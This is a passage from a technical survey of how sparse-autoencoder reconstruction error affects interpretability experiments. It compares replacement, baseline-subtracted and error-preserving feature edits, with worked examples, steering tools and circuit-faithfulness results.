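Features that the dictionary hasn't learned are a problem mainly for tests that replace the model's activations with the reconstruction. Suppose a model answers "Paris" by combining a feature for France with one for capital cities, and the dictionary has only the first. The replacement removes the information about capitals before the researcher edits anything, so the model may already fail. If it does, zeroing the France feature changes little, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that feature. An edit that leaves the error in place avoids this problem, but the error may still contain part of the concept the researcher meant to remove.

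With shrinkage, zeroing the feature removes too little. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, give a formula for it that they credit to Wright and Sharkey. If training averages the squared error over the $d$ dimensions of the activation and penalizes the total feature activation with coefficient $c$, an isolated feature of true strength $g$ adds $(g - z)^2/d + cz$ to the loss. This is smallest at

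$$z = g - \frac{cd}{2}$$

The shortfall is the same number of units at every strength, so it matters most when the feature is weakly active. With a shortfall of 1, a true strength of 2 is encoded as 1, and anything below 1 becomes zero. If the researcher zeroes the feature and keeps the error, the edit subtracts only the encoded strength $z$ and leaves the shortfall in the activation. When the true strength is 2, half of the feature remains after the ablation.

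Ge and colleagues correct this after training. They freeze the encoder so that the same features stay active on each token, then train the decoder and a scaling factor for the features without the sparsity penalty.

Other mistakes on learned features can produce an effect where there should be none. Suppose the encoder gives a feature a strength of 5 on a token where its true strength is zero. The reconstruction then contains a $5d_i$ term that is not in the activation, and the error contains $-5d_i$, which cancels it. If the researcher zeroes the feature and keeps the error, the result is $x - 5d_i$. The edit has pushed the activation to $-5$ along a direction where it had been at zero, so a change in the output would not show that the model was using the feature.

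The dense remainder could be Gaussian noise or a nonlinear code, among other things. A wider dictionary of the same kind would not capture it, so replacing the activations with the reconstruction always deletes it. If later layers use it, this replacement will always damage the model somewhat, and adding the error back is the only way to preserve it.

In practice a researcher sees only the total error. Engels and colleagues suggest that its linear part is mostly unlearned features and dense remainder, and that its nonlinear part is mostly the SAE's mistakes on learned features. They tested the method on synthetic data, using an SAE's reconstructions as activations with known features and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense remainder correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise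 added to the reconstruction. However, the method failed on synthetic activations built from random directions, even without noise. The split is informative about the error on average, but it seems too uncertain for identifying what the error contains on a single token.

### Wider dictionaries and better encoders

The most direct way to shrink the error is to train a larger SAE. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the unexplained share of variance in their GPT-4 autoencoders, with $n$ features in total and $k$ active per token:

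$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term falls as the dictionary size $n$ grows. The second doesn't contain $n$, so for a given $k$, a larger dictionary doesn't reduce it.

For $k = 32$, the constant is 0.20. With 16 million features, the first term is 0.10, so the SAE leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained. Halving the first term would take about 70 times as many features. More active features help a little. At $k = 128$, the constant is 0.18 and the first term is 0.05. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

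This constant comes from curve fitting and describes dictionaries of the sizes that people can train, not the infinitely wide dictionary mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues didn't expect it and suggest that activations also contain other kinds of structure and, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Results from Engels and colleagues suggest that some of the constant comes from the SAE itself. In their extrapolation for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total error levels off above the nonlinear part. If they are right about what the parts contain, the constant consists of both a dense remainder and mistakes on learned features.

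Mistakes by the encoder might be fixable without a wider dictionary. The encoder computes all feature activations in a single pass, and a slower search could find a better combination of the same decoder directions. Engels and colleagues tried gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that picks directions and adjusts their strengths for each activation separately, using the same number of active features as the original SAE. It reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged, so the encoder's poor choice of features seems to explain little of the error. Pursuit also complicates feature tests because it gives features different strengths from the encoder's, so a label based on when the encoder activates a feature may no longer fit.

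### Training on the model's output

Another approach is to allow a large error but try to make it less harmful. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the reconstruction term in the training loss with the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' outputs. They argue that an ordinary SAE uses features to represent whatever varies a lot in the activations, even if it has no effect on later layers.

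However, an SAE can achieve a low KL divergence in two ways. It may drop content that the model doesn't use, which is what Braun and colleagues wanted, or it may produce a different activation that happens to lead to the same output. Suppose later layers use only the sum of two coordinates, and the activation is $(3, 1)$. A reconstruction of $(0, 4)$ gives the same output, although its error is longer than the activation. If the SAE has one feature for each coordinate, zeroing the second feature in this reconstruction reduces the sum from 4 to 0, and zeroing the first does nothing. A researcher would conclude that the model relies entirely on the second coordinate, although the first contributed three quarters of the original sum.

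Braun and colleagues foresaw this and also trained a version with an added penalty for differences in activations at all later layers. The table compares the three kinds of SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with similar numbers of active features.

| Training target | Active features per token | Live features in dictionary | Rise in loss on splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the same layer | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
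| Output | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |

Training on the output more than halves the damage, but the activations of the output-only SAE were much further from the originals at layer 6 and at every later layer. Its features also changed a lot when Braun and colleagues retrained it from a different random starting point, while the features of the other two kinds of SAE were fairly stable. If many different sets of features give the same output, an effect from zeroing one feature is poor evidence that the original model uses it. The version with the additional penalty is a better choice for feature tests. Its activations in later layers were about as close to the originals as those of an ordinary SAE, though they were still further off at layer 6.

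Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 activations along the directions of features that were inactive on the text, using SAEs with about 30 active features. The output-only SAE's features changed the predictions least, and for short pushes, an ordinary SAE's features changed them most. This surprised Lee and Heimersheim, since one might expect features trained on the output to affect it more. They caution that comparing SAEs with the same number of active features may be unfair, because output-trained SAEs explain more of the model's performance with that number.

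End-to-end training is also slow, taking 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training in the experiments of Braun and colleagues. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that most of the benefit can be achieved with much less compute. Karvonen trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M normally, then used a mixture of KL divergence and squared error for only the last 25 million tokens. This short fine-tune reduced the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data, except with only 20 active features per token, where the fine-tuning had not converged.

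A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which is a very restricted change, produced more than half of this gain. A small linear layer placed after the SAE produced about 60% of it, and adding such a layer to an SAE that Karvonen had already fine-tuned brought almost no further gain. The layer receives only the reconstruction, so it has no access to anything the SAE left out. Much of the avoidable damage therefore seems to come from a simple, systematic distortion in the reconstruction, and correcting it doesn't show that the SAE has found the missing features.

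Keeping squared error in the mixture matters because it keeps the reconstructions closer to the true activations. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the reconstructions were significantly further away, although the loss on new text was practically the same. Comparing the two SAEs by splicing loss would not have revealed this difference.

SAEs with better splicing scores also did not reliably have better features for interventions. Karvonen tested the fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The ReLU SAEs improved on a test of whether editing features can change one attribute of a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as its language. They got worse on a test of whether ablating features can remove a false association from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and roughly the reverse. SAEs trained end to end from scratch scored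 notably lower on several of these tests, despite similar splicing losses. Karvonen suggests they may score lower because they represent a tangled computation more faithfully, which is possible but hard to check.

A researcher who has to use a spliced model should probably prefer an SAE with the short mixed fine-tune, and report the squared error as well as the KL divergence. Karvonen also compares his method with fine-tuning the language model around a fixed SAE. That reduces the damage too, but a feature test would then examine the altered model rather than the original.

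### ScopeSAE

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, reported reconstructions that give a lower loss than the original activations. Their SAE doesn't belong to one layer. For each token, and for each of layers 3 to 11 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compute the score

$$s_l = \nabla_{x_l} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot x_l$$

Each layer's score estimates how far the log-probability of the next token would fall if the activation at layer $l$ were zeroed. The researchers choose the layer with the highest score, train a single TopK SAE on the chosen activations, and write each reconstruction back only at the chosen layer. With 64 active features per token, splicing in the reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10 nats.

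The score used to choose the layer depends on the next token, which is also the token that the loss measures. The choice of layer can therefore carry information about the answer, even though the activation itself depends only on earlier text. Suppose that splicing at either of two layers changes the log-probability of the right token by $+0.5$ or $-0.7$, independently and with equal probability. Splicing at a fixed layer raises the loss by 0.1 on average. Someone who knows the answer and always picks the better layer gets $+0.5$ three times out of four, which lowers the average loss by 0.2. These numbers are made up, but the scoring rule also tends to favor layers where splicing helps. A high score marks a layer where a stronger activation would make the right token more likely, and the reconstructions typically enlarge the component along the gradient, to a median of 1.28 times its original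 size.

Zeng and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they chose the layer using the model's own most probable token instead of the true next token, and the loss still fell by 0.206 nats. This is strong evidence that the result doesn't require the true next token. In the second, they applied the selection rule to separately trained single-layer SAEs, and the effect did not appear, which suggests that choosing the layer isn't enough without an SAE trained on the chosen activations.

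Even so, a lower loss doesn't make the reconstruction more faithful. ScopeSAE's KL divergence from the original output was 4.5 times that of the ordinary TopK SAE, and its squared error was nearly twice as large. The drop in loss implies that the original model's probabilities didn't match the text perfectly, because any change to perfectly matched probabilities would raise the expected loss. Such a mismatch is plausible for a model tuned to follow instructions and tested on web text. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to bring the output back towards the original model's, the KL divergence fell by 80% and the loss rose to 0.07 nats above the original.

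Their explanation is that the SAE discards content perpendicular to the direction that matters for the prediction. A small change perpendicular to the gradient has almost no effect on the prediction, but adding the discarded content back raised the loss by 0.33 nats, which is large enough to show that later layers respond to it.

In a test of reliance, the spliced model must compute what the original computes, including its mistakes, so the fine-tuned version is better even though its loss is higher. ScopeSAE also makes it less clear where an edit takes place. Of 100 features that Zeng and colleagues examined, 87 drew all their activations from a single layer. The other 13 drew theirs from several layers, so clamping one of them would intervene at different depths on different tokens.

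## Replacing the activation or keeping the error: how to insert a feature edit

No available SAE dictionary eliminates the reconstruction error, and later layers use information in it, so every feature test must either keep the error or drop it. A researcher who drops it must also decide whether to compare the edited run with the original model or with the model running on the unedited reconstruction. This gives three procedures, which can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters at all.

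### Three procedures

Let $F(v)$ be the output we measure, such as the logit of one token, when the next layer receives the vector $v$ at the chosen token position. An ordinary run gives $F(x)$, and splicing in the reconstruction gives $F(\hat{x})$. Changing feature $i$'s activation from $z_i$ to $c$ shifts the reconstruction by $\delta = (c - z_i)\,d_i$, since the other terms of the sum stay the same.

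Procedure A replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction and compares the result with the original model:

1. Run the model normally and record $F(x)$.
2. Encode $x$, change $z_i$ to $c$, and decode. This gives $\hat{x} + \delta$.
3. Run the model with $\hat{x} + \delta$ in place of $x$.
4. Report $F(\hat{x} + \delta) - F(x)$.

Procedure B makes the same replacement but compares it with the reconstruction-only baseline:

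1. Encode and decode $x$ with no edit, run the model on the result, and record $F(\hat{x})$.
2. Run the model with $\hat{x} + \delta$ in place of $x$.
3. Report $F(\hat{x} + \delta) - F(\hat{x})$.

Procedure C is the error-preserving edit:

1. Run the model normally and record $F(x)$.
2. Encode and decode $x$ with no edit, and compute $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change $z_i$ to $c$, decode again, and add $e$.
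4. Run the model on the sum, $x'$, and report $F(x') - F(x)$.

A and B share the same edited run, so getting B after A takes only one more run per prompt. The two results differ by $F(\hat{x}) - F(x)$, the damage from splicing. By Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2 small, this difference would inflate the average effect of a feature about sevenfold.

### Why most of the SAE drops out of procedure C

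Writing out the sum in procedure C gives

$$x' = \underbrace{b_{dec} + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j d_j + c\,d_i}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} + \underbrace{x - b_{dec} - \sum_j z_j d_j}_{e} = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

The bias and all the other features appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. The edit then uses only two things from the SAE, the decoder direction $d_i$ and the encoder output $z_i$, which sets how far the activation moves. If the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is zero and the edit adds $c\,d_i$.

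Two SAEs that agree on $d_i$ and $z_i$ therefore give the same edit, even if one explains 95% of the variance and the other 60%. Splicing damage doesn't affect the result, although an SAE that reconstructs badly may be more likely to have the wrong $d_i$ or $z_i$. So a convincing result from procedure C is no evidence that the rest of the dictionary is good.

The short formula is also easier to run. With a ReLU SAE, the researcher needs only one row of the encoder to compute $z_i$. A TopK SAE needs every row, because whether feature $i$ is among the $k$ largest depends on the other features. The short formula also mostly avoids the small rounding errors that subtracting the reconstruction and adding it back can introduce in 16-bit arithmetic.

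Templeton and colleagues used procedure C to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. They split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, clamped a specific feature to a specific value, and left the error unchanged. They then ran the later layers on the sum of the modified reconstruction and the error. They did this at every token position of every input.

They also allowed $c$ to be negative. The encoder never outputs a negative number, but the formula is still valid with one, and the edit then adds a negative multiple of the decoder direction. One of their features responds to errors in computer code. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted what the code would have output without the bug. Clamping it to a large positive value on correct code made the model invent an error message.

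### A worked example

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and the dictionary has two features, with $d_1 = (1,0,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1,0)$ and no bias. On some token, $x = (3,1,1)$ and the encoder gives $z = (2.5, 1)$. The reconstruction is $(2.5, 1, 0)$ and the error is $(0.5, 0, 1)$. The encoder has undershot feature 1 by 0.5, and the dictionary has no feature for the third coordinate. The rest of the model computes

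$$F = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_3 - 2)$$

The original activation gives an output of 2, and the reconstruction gives 0.5. The table shows what happens when the researcher zeroes each feature.

| | Zeroing feature 2 | Zeroing feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited vector, error dropped | (2.5, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Output | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edited vector, error kept | (3, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) |
| Output | 2 | 0 |
| Effect under A | −1.5 | −2 |
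| Effect under B | 0 | −0.5 |
| Effect under C | 0 | −2 |

The output ignores the second coordinate, so feature 2 is inert. But procedure A gives it an effect of −1.5, all of which comes from dropping the error. The effect would be the same for any other inert feature, so someone who tested a hundred inert features this way could conclude that the model relies on all of them. The ranking of features on a single prompt would still be correct, because A adds the same amount to every effect, but the sizes would be wrong.

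Procedure B gives the correct effect for feature 2 but only a quarter of the effect for feature 1. Splicing has already lowered the output from 2 to 0.5, and the output can't go below zero, so zeroing feature 1 can lower it by only another 0.5. Subtracting a baseline works only if the effects of dropping the error and zeroing the feature are additive. Here, dropping the error lowers the output by 1.5 and zeroing feature 1 with the error in place lowers it by 2, but doing both lowers it by 2 rather than 3.5.

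Without the floor at zero, $F$ would be linear, and both B and C would give −2.5 for feature 1. For a smooth $F$ and small changes, the gap between them is approximately

$$\big[F(x+\delta) - F(x)\big] - \big[F(\hat{x}+\delta) - F(\hat{x})\big] \approx \delta^{\top} H\, e$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. The gap is zero if the rest of the model is linear, and otherwise tends to grow with both the edit and the error. The later layers of a language model contain normalization, attention and neurons with nonlinear responses, so there is little reason to expect it to be zero.

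B can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose instead that the later layers compute $F = \min(2,\; x_1 + x_3)$, so any total above 2 has no further effect. The original activation and the reconstruction both give 2, so splicing doesn't change the output. Zeroing feature 1 in the reconstruction then gives 0, an effect of −2. Under C, the error still contributes 0.5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the third, so the output is 1.5 and the effect is only −0.5. Dropping the error changes the output only when the feature is removed too, so B and C can disagree even if the splicing loss on the test prompts is exactly zero.

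### When to use each procedure

Procedure A has little to recommend it as a test of a single feature, since one extra run per prompt turns it into B.

B is useful when the researcher wants to know about the spliced model. Claiming that a list of features explains how a model does a task implies that those features are enough, and keeping the error would let unexplained content contribute to the output. In the last example, the third coordinate supports the output under procedure C even though the dictionary has no feature for it. B shows what the features do without the error. The spliced model must still be able to do the task, so a researcher who uses B should report $F(x)$ alongside $F(\hat{x})$. Preserving that ability is harder when activations are replaced at several layers, because earlier replacements may shift the inputs to later SAEs away from their training data, as *ReSAE* (2026)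 points out.

For a claim about the original model, C is the better default. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe stronger evidence about a feature's role in a mechanism as including controls for the reconstruction error. But under C, part of the concept may remain in the error, as with the 0.5 that stays in the first coordinate when the researcher zeroes feature 1. If the threshold in the first example were 1 instead of 2, the output would fall from 3 to 0.5 under C, whereas removing the first coordinate completely would bring it to 0.

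The edited sum may also be unnatural. The encoder undershot feature 1 only because the feature was active, so text without the concept would probably have an error of $(0, 0, 1)$ rather than $(0.5, 0, 1)$. Procedure C therefore adds the error from text with the concept to features that represent text without it. Dropping the error doesn't fix this, because ordinary activations always have some error.

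Running both B and C on the same prompts takes little compute, and differences between their results are informative. If zeroing a feature has a large effect under C but almost none under B, splicing had probably already broken the behaviour. The error probably contains something that can substitute for the feature if the effect is large under B but small under C.

### Robot policies

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) encountered an extreme case of the problem with B in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. To check the SAEs, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured how often the simulated robot completed its task.

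| Part of the model | Variance explained | Success, original | Success, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

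When a reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance replaced the activation at layer 16 of OpenVLA, the robot never succeeded. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 levels. Jin and colleagues think that small reconstruction errors shift some of these levels and that the mistakes compound as the robot acts on them. In the failed runs, the robot typically almost stopped moving and didn't recover, because staying still gave it no new view of the scene to correct its actions.

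When the baseline success rate is 0%, procedure B cannot show that a feature matters for success, because the rate cannot fall any further. Procedure A would make every feature edit appear to cause complete failure. Jin and colleagues tested features with procedure C, multiplying the chosen feature activations by a factor $\alpha$ and adding the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activation. For one feature, this adds $(\alpha - 1)\,z_i d_i$. Editing individual OpenVLA features in this way measurably lowered the robot's success rate when the features were ones whose activation changed at recurring moments in its movement.

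In π0.5, splicing did almost no harm in either the backbone or the action expert. Under procedure C, the backbone barely reacted to edits of single features, while the action expert collapsed under edits to features chosen by nearly any of the ranking scores. So low splicing damage doesn't imply that a feature edit will have a small or specific effect. Jin and colleagues still used the spliced success rate to choose which layers to study, which is reasonable as a check on the dictionary.

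### Image patches and physics networks

In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues keep the error for a different reason: their output is a picture. They edit one feature in a vision model's patches (the small squares into which it divides an image) and use a separate decoder to turn the patches back into an image, so a person can see what the feature contributes. They call it naive to replace the patches with the edited reconstruction, because the SAE's errors can affect every dimension and would mix with the intended change.

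The edit adds $(\gamma - 1)\,z_i d_i$ to the original patch, where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 returns the original image, and a negative $\gamma$ pushes the feature below zero. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is strongest, which are the smallest set of at least four that accounts for 80% or more of its total activation.

To test whether the edited pictures were informative, the researchers asked a language model to predict which of two new images would activate a feature more strongly. The language model already had examples of high and low activation, and adding the edited pictures raised its accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on two datasets of birds and one of cars. On ImageNet, a more general collection, accuracy fell by 0.7 points for one vision model and rose by 0.4 for the other. These modest gains measure the pictures' value as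 evidence, not the difference between procedures A and C.

The choice between B and C makes no difference in a third case. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on the last hidden layer of small networks that solve differential equations, such as the equation for heat flow. They edit the original hidden state by subtracting $\alpha z_i d_i$, and describe this as bypassing the SAE decoder. The edit does use a decoder direction, so more precisely it bypasses the reconstruction. The network's output $u$ is a linear function of this layer, with weights $W_{out}$, so

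$$u(\hat{x} + \delta) - u(\hat{x}) = W_{out}\,\delta = u(x + \delta) - u(x)$$

B and C therefore give identical effects at every point of the solution, and only A would be wrong. Patil and colleagues found that removing the features best aligned with physical quantities produced changes 1.2 to 4.2 times more spatially concentrated than removing components found by two standard statistical methods. Procedure B would have given the same result.

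Before encoding, they standardize each hidden unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so their SAEs' decoder directions are in standardized units. Editing the original activation therefore requires multiplying each coordinate of the step by that unit's standard deviation. Forgetting this changes the step's direction as well as its length. If an SAE instead divides the whole activation by a single number, as Templeton and colleagues' does, forgetting to rescale changes only the length, but the step may then be so short that it appears to do nothing.

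### Adding the decoder direction alone

Much of the work on steering skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, $x + \alpha d_i$. This keeps the reconstruction error because it adds to the original activation instead of replacing it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out SAE research, uses this method. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran et al., 2026) also adds a fixed vector and constructs it in five ways, one of which uses SAE features.

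Adding $\alpha d_i$ is the same as clamping the feature to $\alpha$ with procedure C only when the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature has strength 0 on one token and 4 on the next. Clamping it to 10 adds 10 units on the first token and 6 on the second, while a fixed addition of 10 raises it to 14 on the second. The difference matters most when turning the feature off. Subtracting 4 units everywhere removes the feature from the second token but pushes it to −4 on the first, so a change in the output could come from a token where the feature was never active. Fixed addition is therefore fine for steering but unsuitable for testing whether the model relies on a feature.

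Ye and colleagues report the best success rate they found over a grid of layers and strengths. This measures how well a vector can steer the model, but gives little information about what the model normally does with that direction.

Since the edit only adds a vector, the direction doesn't have to come from an SAE. Templeton and colleagues built alternative vectors by subtracting the average activation on a few negative examples from the average on a few positive ones. In two of seven cases, these vectors worked about as well as the features, and in the other five only the features gave useful steering. But they had chosen the seven cases because feature steering worked in them, so the comparison favours the features.

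A mixed method, in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), has a less obvious consequence. They encode positive and negative examples of a concept, keep the $k$ features that differ most between the two groups, set the rest to zero, and add the reconstruction error back. One of their steering vectors is the difference between the two group averages:

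$$v = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \big(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\big)\, d_i + \big(\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-}\big)$$

The last term is the average difference in the error. The error cancels in procedure C, but here it becomes part of the edit. If the dictionary lacks a feature for the concept, this term may account for much of the steering effect. A researcher who wants to attribute the effect to the selected features would need to test the vector without this term.

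### Library defaults

Someone who copies an example from a library's documentation may run procedure A without intending to. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a common Python library for working with SAEs, has an example that zeroes a feature without turning on the error term. To get procedure C, the user has to set `use_error_term = True` before attaching the SAE to the model. Another example, for the NNsight library, also uses procedure A, zeroing the ten strongest features at every position and overwriting the activation with the decoded result.

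When the error term is on in SAELens, the user can edit the error separately, and setting it to zero gives the reconstruction-only baseline. One script can therefore run all three procedures. According to the SAELens guide, the default way of loading a model may process its weights and alter the activations, which can break an SAE trained on the raw activations. The encoder might then return the wrong $z_i$ in a feature test.

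Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a website where users can steer open models with published features. By default, the site adds the strength times the vector. The page describes a negative strength as removing the feature, but a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the feature is active, so it isn't an ablation.

Neuronpedia also offers a method that keeps the part of the activation perpendicular to the vector and multiplies the part along it by the chosen strength. A strength of zero removes everything along that direction. In the first worked example, this turns $(3,1,1)$ into $(0,1,1)$, removing the 0.5 that procedure C leaves behind. But it also removes what other features contribute along that direction. If another feature has strength 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $d_i$, it loses its 1.5 units along $d_i$. Another option caps the activation's component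 along the vector.

Other tools are more limited. *Easily Evaluate SAE Steered Models with EleutherAI* reports that EleutherAI's tool for benchmarking steered models could only add a fixed multiple of a feature when the post appeared. The company Goodfire had deprecated its interface for steering Llama 3, along with the API, by February 2026, according to an update to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

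Anyone who writes their own version of procedure C should compute the error before editing the feature. Computing it afterwards, from the edited reconstruction, gives

$$(\hat{x} + \delta) + \big[x - (\hat{x} + \delta)\big] = x$$

so the error cancels the edit and every feature appears to be inert. Two quick runs catch most mistakes. Setting $c = z_i$ should reproduce the original output up to rounding, which fails if the code has dropped the error. Setting $c$ to an enormous value should change the output drastically, which fails if the error has cancelled the edit.

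## Handling the error when several layers are edited or traced

Procedure C handles the error at the edited layer. Researchers often use another SAE at a later layer, either to see which features carry the effect onwards or to edit a second feature there. This SAE has its own reconstruction error, which the earlier edit usually changes. The researcher can let that error change or hold it at its value from the unedited run.

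### Recomputed and frozen errors

Suppose a model has SAEs at layers 1 and 2, and the researcher zeroes feature A at layer 1 using procedure C. The effect can reach the output by two routes:

- feature A → feature B at layer 2 → output
- feature A → reconstruction error at layer 2 → output

The second route exists if something at layer 2 depends on A but the layer 2 SAE doesn't capture it. Let $x'$ be the activation at layer 2 after the edit, $\hat{x}'$ its reconstruction, and $e$ the layer 2 error from the unedited run. If the researcher recomputes the error, the next layer receives

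$$\hat{x}' + (x' - \hat{x}') = x'$$

which is what the original model would have computed after the edit at layer 1. If the researcher freezes the error, the next layer receives $\hat{x}' + e$, which cuts off the second route.

For example, suppose A has strength 4, and layer 2 turns a strength of $a$ into the activation $(a, a/2)$. The layer 2 SAE has only feature B, with direction $(1, 0)$, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. In the unedited run, the activation is $(4, 2)$, the error is $(0, 2)$ and the output is 6.

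| Error at layer 2 | Reconstruction after zeroing A | Error added back | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | −6 |
| Frozen | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | −4 |

The total effect is −6, of which −4 passes through B and −2 through the error. Freezing the error can also make an effect look larger. If layer 2 computed $(a, -a/2)$ instead, the output would fall from 2 to 0 with a recomputed error, but to −2 with a frozen one, because the frozen error would still subtract 2 after the feature it had partly offset was gone.

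Recomputing the error is therefore the right way to test whether the model relies on A, while freezing it is the right way to measure how much of the effect the named features at layer 2 carry. The difference between the two runs measures how much of the effect passed through the error.

If the researcher also edits B, the edit must use B's strength in the current run. In the example, zeroing A has already reduced B to zero, so subtracting B's old strength of 4 would push it to −4.

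### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

With SAEs throughout a model, researchers can try to find a circuit, a small part of the computation that accounts for some behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained 19 SAEs: one for the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and three for each of the six layers, covering the attention output, the residual stream and the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, the layer's block of neurons).

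They rewrote each activation as its features plus its error, which left the model's output unchanged, and treated the model as a graph. Each feature at each token position was a node with a single number as its value, and each error was a node whose value was a vector of 512 numbers.

The main task was subject-verb agreement. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measured output $m$ could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the researcher runs the first prompt but gives that node its value from the second. Running the model once for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients:

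$$\text{score}(z_i) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\big(z_i^{\text{patch}} - z_i\big), \qquad \text{score}(e) = \nabla_e m \cdot \big(e^{\text{patch}} - e\big)$$

Here "patch" marks the value from the second prompt. Feature and error scores are in the same units, so one threshold can select both. In practice, the gradient was averaged over ten points between the two values, because a single gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

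These gradients also depend on whether the error is frozen or recomputed. If the software differentiates through $e = x - \hat{x}$, the error cancels every change, as in the coding mistake described earlier, and every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they compute the gradient for features at the same layer. This alone would also freeze the error for nodes in earlier layers, so they pass the gradient directly from the activation after the SAE to the activation before it. An early feature's score then includes effects that travel through later errors. In the two-layer example, A would score −6.

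### Faithfulness and what happens without error nodes

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues ran the model with every node outside it set to its average over the dataset at that token position. This is mean ablation. The average keeps what all the prompts share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and removes what differs between them. They then computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

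where $m(M)$ is the average output of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ is the output with every node averaged. If the full model scores 3, the fully averaged model 1 and the circuit 2.5, faithfulness is 0.75. They started the test at layer 2, since earlier components mostly respond to particular words, which may not appear in new prompts.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But the smaller circuit can include error nodes, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing those with neurons is unfair. A single error node may contain any number of features that the autoencoder did not learn, and all of them count toward the circuit's faithfulness score.

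They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Taking out the attention and MLP errors did moderate harm. Taking out the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach. They plotted these results without giving the values, but they did report how much damage each SAE did when spliced in alone:

| SAEs on | Variance explained | Rise in loss on splicing | Effect of removing the error nodes |
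|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 | Severe |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 | Milder (removed together with attention) |
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 | Milder (removed together with MLP) |

The residual stream is the worst affected, as with the splicing losses for Gemma Scope 2, although the variance explained is similar for all three. *RelP* (2025) found the same ordering using a different method to estimate the scores. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

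Marks and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which they call completeness. They ablated only the circuit and computed the faithfulness of what remained, which should ideally be 0. Ablating a few features was enough to eliminate the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors intact. The errors therefore can't produce the behaviour by themselves, and it seems the features can't either.

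The circuits that people read are smaller than those in the faithfulness curves. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, few enough to label by hand. These nodes suggest a plausible algorithm: some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others move this information past the end of the clause. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so this description accounts for about a fifth of the performance.

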